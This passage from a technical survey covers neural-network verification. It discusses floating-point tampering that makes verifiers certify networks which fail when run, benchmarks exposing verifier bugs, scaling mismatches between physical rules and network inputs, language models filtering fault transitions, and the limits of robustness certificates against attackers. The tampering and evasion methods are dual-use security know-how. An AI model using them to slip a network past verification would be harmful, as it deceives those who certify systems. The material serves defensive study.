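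They then ran eight verifiers in ten set-ups on the first 100 test digits. A verifier that covered every possible computing environment would have certified none of those digits.

| What changes the network's behaviour | Environments in which it failed | Verifier set-ups that missed this |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | one of two precisions | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
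| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

All three set-ups that used β-CROWN, which the 2026 competition winner builds on, were among those that missed the harder version. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on that version to luck, since a verifier that computes wider ranges may happen to include the bad result.

The last row is the weakest evidence, because the network never failed in any environment the researchers tried. They argue that nobody can list every order a complex computer might use, so a verifier should account for all of them. The attack also requires someone to tamper with the network before verification, so it mainly endangers people who certify networks from a supplier they don't trust. In a network nobody has tampered with, rounding errors are usually tiny and shouldn't invalidate a certificate with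 a comfortable margin, though they may invalidate one with almost no margin. Cordeiro and colleagues cite earlier work that searched for floating-point counterexamples to real-number certificates and found some.

Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that solves the problem, but they expect one to need strong assumptions about the computer. If the order, precision and rounding are fixed and known, a verifier can follow the same steps, and its bounds will hold for the running network. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the order that gives the worst result. The researchers suspect that this is NP-hard, and prove that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find it. Another option is to run the network on whole numbers, whose sum is the same in any order as long as it stays within the range the computer can store. But Cordeiro and colleagues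 point out that these networks need different methods from those in mainstream verifiers.

### Verifiers with known answers to find

The verifier may also contain mistakes, and these are hard to find when nobody knows the right answer. In the yearly competition, a counterexample settles a case because anyone can check it by running the network on it. If no tool finds one, the organisers treat the network as robust, which assumes that the tools are sound.

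Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, avoid this assumption by constructing networks whose robustness follows from their design. One design relies on differences such as

ReLU(s + 0.1) − ReLU(s),

which can never be negative, because ReLU never falls as its input rises. But if s ranges from −1 to 1, a verifier that treats the two terms as unrelated gets a lower bound of −1. The designers can add more of these pairs to make the problem harder while the right answer stays the same.

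They gave five verifiers 225 robust cases and ten minutes for each.

| Verifier | Proved robust | Wrongly called not robust | Timeout or no verdict | Error or unsupported network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Only the eight verdicts in the third column are wrong. A timeout leaves the user without a certificate, but it is not a false verdict. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the wrong verdicts to numerical tolerances, the small differences that a program ignores. In some cases, the permitted change was 99.9% of the distance to the nearest real counterexample. A false "not robust" verdict may lead someone to reject a good network, but they can check it by running the network on the supposed counterexample.

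A false "robust" verdict is more dangerous, and these 225 cases can't reveal one because every network in them is robust. In separate tests on networks that were not robust, the researchers found a verifier that made this mistake. To certify a picture of a 3, a verifier has to rule out every other digit. With certain settings, this one checked several alternatives but reported only the last result. If an attacker could turn the 3 into a 4 but not into a 9, and the verifier checked the 9 last, it could report that the network was robust. The developers have since fixed the bug, and the paper does not name the tool.

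The right answers in this benchmark are less certain than the paper claims. The paper says all 225 cases come with proofs, but for the 22 that use polynomial networks it describes only a search for counterexamples from 50 random starting points, which could miss one. This probably doesn't affect the eight wrong verdicts, because Marabou and nnenum could not process the polynomial networks and the paper lists NeuralSAT's failures on them as timeouts.

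An independent proof checker would protect users from a bug like the one above. Marabou can already write out proofs for a checker, and Cordeiro and colleagues report that a checker with exact arithmetic is more reliable but slower. A checker would not expose the networks that Szász and colleagues altered, because a proof about real numbers can be correct and still not describe what the computer does.

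### From metres to network inputs

Even when the network runs on the right computer, a correct proof may describe the wrong physical situation. As with the braking car, the safety rule is stated in physical units, but the network receives rescaled inputs. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues use the term *embedding gap* for the difficulty of connecting proofs about the physical quantities to proofs about the rescaled inputs.

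Their example is a car on a straight road six metres wide. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and a network corrects its sideways speed using the current and previous readings of a position sensor. The sensor can be wrong by 0.25 metres, so while the car is on the road, it reads at most 3.25 metres from the centre. If p is the current reading, q the previous one and y the network's output, the car stays on the road as long as

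−1.25 < y + 2p − q < 1.25

whenever p and q both lie between −3.25 and 3.25. This assumes that the wind never changes by more than one unit per time step.

The network doesn't receive p and q. It receives x₀ = (p + 4)/8 and x₁ = (q + 4)/8, which turn positions from −4 to 4 metres into numbers from 0 to 1. The limits of ±3.25 metres become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the rule becomes

2.75 < y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ < 5.25.

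The formula doesn't visibly describe a road, so a mistake in it is easy to overlook. Suppose an engineer calculates the limits as if the scale ran from −5 to 5 metres. The verifier would then check inputs from 0.175 to 0.825, which for this network correspond to only 2.6 metres on either side of the centre. The proof could succeed without covering the edges of the road, where the car most needs to steer correctly.

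Daggitt and colleagues' tool, also called Vehicle, lets a designer write the rule once, in metres, together with the scaling. It then produces a penalty for training the network, the queries for Marabou, and a statement for Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The researchers used Agda to prove that any controller that obeys the rule keeps the car on the road. Vehicle also stores a digital fingerprint of the network file. If someone retrains the network, the fingerprint won't match and the old proof no longer applies.

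For verification, Vehicle accepts only linear rules, which add up fixed multiples of the inputs and outputs. It assumes that networks calculate with real numbers, so the rounding problem remains. Daggitt and colleagues proved that the translations for training and verification are correct, but not the one into Agda. Agda must also accept Vehicle's verification result without checking it. The researchers call the car a toy example and say that their approach doesn't yet transfer easily to vision or language, where no one can state exactly what a correct answer is.

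Categorical inputs can cause a mismatch too. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a "yes" or "no" input, which the network receives as 0 or 1. Checking the two values separately is exact, but the computation grows quickly when there are many categories, so engineers usually have the verifier check the whole range from 0 to 1. A proof for that range also covers the two real values, but the verifier may reject a safe network because of a counterexample such as 0.97, which no possible input produces.

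They compare eight existing tools against five needs, which include addressing the embedding gap, accounting for differences between the verified and the running network, and producing proofs that another program can check. Only Vehicle addresses the embedding gap, and no tool meets all five needs. The comparison isn't independent, since two of its authors also worked on Vehicle.

### When the plant departs from its model

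The proof about the car also depends on assumptions about the wind and the sensor. If a machine behaves in a way its designers did not account for, the proof no longer applies, just as the rule for the water tank failed when it rained. In *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026) try to find out in advance how much unexpected behaviour a system can tolerate.

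One of their examples is a machine that processes one part at a time and passes it to a buffer with room for one part. A controller called a supervisor decides when a new part may enter and must never let the buffer overflow. The model of the machine and buffer has six states and three actions. A *transition* is a step from one state to another through an action, so there are 6 × 3 × 6 = 108 conceivable transitions. The model contains seven of them, and the other 101 represent possible faults. Several faults can occur together, so there are 2¹⁰¹ combinations.

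No computer can check them all, and many are absurd, since a machine can't, for example, deliver a part it never received. The researchers therefore ask a language model to pick out the transitions that could really happen. A symbolic program then tests every combination of these transitions and reports the largest combinations under which the supervisor still prevents an overflow.

GPT-5.2 kept 18 transitions, which gives 262,144 combinations. The supervisor could tolerate 15 of the 18 together, but not a failed unloading, in which a part stays in the buffer after an attempt to release it. The supervisor then treats the buffer as empty and lets in another part, so the buffer overflows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 26 transitions, and the program could not test all 67 million combinations in 24 hours.

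#### What a wrong filter costs

The guarantee covers only combinations of the transitions that the language model kept. If the model discards one that can happen, the guarantee is lost for every situation in which that transition occurs, even alongside faults the program found harmless. Two faults that are harmless separately can together cause an accident, if the first leads to a state that was previously unreachable and the second leads from there to the accident. If GPT-5.2 had discarded the failed unloading, the analysis would have produced no warning about it. Keeping an implausible transition is a smaller mistake, since it mostly adds computing time and perhaps a needless warning.

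Shih and colleagues judged by hand which of the suggested transitions were feasible. One can calculate from their counts how many feasible transitions each language model missed but the other found.

| System | Feasible transitions found by at least one model | Missed by GPT-5.2 | Missed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine and buffer | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| Therac-25 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Communication protocol | 65 | 55 | 5 |

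The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients overdoses, some of them fatal. In the model of this machine, the supervisor tolerates an operator who presses "enter" repeatedly but not one who selects the wrong beam and has to choose again. Shih and colleagues write that this weakness matches the fault behind the real accidents.

The result for the communication protocol is the most worrying. GPT-5.2 listed only 10 of at least 65 feasible transitions, so a guarantee based on its list doesn't cover most of what could go wrong. The true numbers may be higher, because both language models may have missed the same transitions. Combining their lists would reduce the risk of missing transitions, but each extra transition doubles the number of combinations. The method also considers only transitions between states already in the model, so it can't cover a fault that puts the plant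 in any other state.

### Does a certificate make a model secure?

An attacker, unlike a fault, can look for whatever a proof leaves out. In *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certificates may give users a false sense of security. They are mainly concerned with certificates which guarantee that a model's answer cannot change within a stated distance of an input. Someone who hears that a model is "certifiably robust" may decide that it needs no other protection.

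Cullen and colleagues discuss the natural reply that partial protection is better than none, and that the researchers who currently use certificates know the limits of those certificates. They answer that the word "guarantee" will mislead less technical users as the methods spread. This is a plausible prediction about how people will behave, but the paper offers no study of anyone who relied too heavily on a certificate. Their technical objections don't depend on this prediction.

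#### Has someone already altered the input?

A certificate does not show whether an input is genuine. For example, suppose a model takes one number as input and answers "A" below 0 and "B" above 0. The original input is −0.1, but an attacker changes it to 0.4. The model now answers "B", and a verifier can correctly certify that changing 0.4 by up to 0.3 would not alter this answer.

The certificate is much more useful if the defender knows how much the attacker can change the input. Suppose the limit is 0.3. If the input that arrives has a certificate for 0.3, the original must lie within the certified range, so the model would have given the original the same answer. In the example, the attacker succeeded only by moving the input by 0.5. Cullen and colleagues accept that the attack cannot have changed the answer in this case, but add that the answer may still be wrong.

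They also warn that certificates can help an attacker by showing where not to look for a successful change. They propose showing certificates only to trusted users. This works against outsiders, but an attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate the same certificates.

#### Distance limits and real attackers

A certificate for one way of measuring distance may say little about another. Some certificates limit the total change to a picture, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Others limit the change to each value separately. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If a certificate allows a total change of 0.5 and the attacker alters every value by the same amount, it covers changes of up to

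0.5 / √3,072 ≈ 0.009

per value, or a little over 2/255. An attack that alters every value by 8/255 falls well outside it, although a person may hardly notice the difference. Shifting or rotating the picture slightly can also produce a large distance while leaving its content intact. Backdoors and the theft of a model are different kinds of attack altogether.

The best response is to choose a perturbation set that fits the threat. The converted limit above is still a valid but small guarantee, and researchers have also certified models against the insertion and deletion of items in a sequence. A generator can describe changes such as snow. But the defender still has to guess what an attacker will do, and the attacker needs only one successful change outside the set. Cullen and colleagues suggest using several kinds of certificate together, which covers more attacks but takes more computing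 time.

#### Test pictures and new inputs

Researchers usually report the share of a standard test set that they could certify. Cullen and colleagues object that these sets are too narrow to predict performance elsewhere. A hospital would learn little about performance on its X-rays from a high share of certified CIFAR-10 pictures. A new picture will also normally lie outside the regions the earlier proofs cover.

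A system can certify each input as it arrives instead of relying on old proofs, but speed is then the main difficulty. The crude bounds for the dashcam frames took a fraction of a second, but α,β-CROWN can take many minutes on one picture, which is far too long for a moving car. *Randomised smoothing*, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, works with almost any network, and many processors can share the work. Its certificates hold only with high probability, and they apply to the vote, not to the original network.

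Another option is a network with a global guarantee. For any two inputs within a distance ε of each other, it must give the same answer or give no answer for at least one of them. This requires a strip between the classes where the network gives no answer. The guarantee covers new inputs as well as test pictures. According to Cullen and colleagues, such networks can be ten times as fast as randomised smoothing, but the method works with fewer network designs and often certifies smaller distances.

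#### What to do without a certificate

Cullen and colleagues regard a missing certificate as the only reliable signal a user can act on. Withholding every uncertified answer, the obvious response, can discard many correct ones. A system that did this with Kaulen's CIFAR-10 network for the 8/255 limit would lose 38% of its correct answers even without an attack. The Sudoku gate could pass a rejected puzzle to a solver, but an image classifier has no such fallback because no solver can work out by logic what a photograph shows.

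Cullen and colleagues would rather treat certificates as one piece of evidence alongside other automatic checks and human reviewers. For example, a hospital might send uncertified scans to a radiologist, and a car might slow down when an input is uncertified. Whether this is practical depends on how many inputs need special treatment, and an attacker can increase that number.

Suppose that a system using the model with one input releases an answer only with a certificate for at least 0.3, and that the attacker can change an input by up to 0.3. An unaltered input at 0.5 qualifies. If the attacker moves it to 0.2, the answer is still "B", but the certificate covers only 0.2, so the system withholds a correct answer. The attacker can't change any answer that the system releases, but can block the answer for any input less than 0.6 from the boundary, which is twice the attacker's limit.
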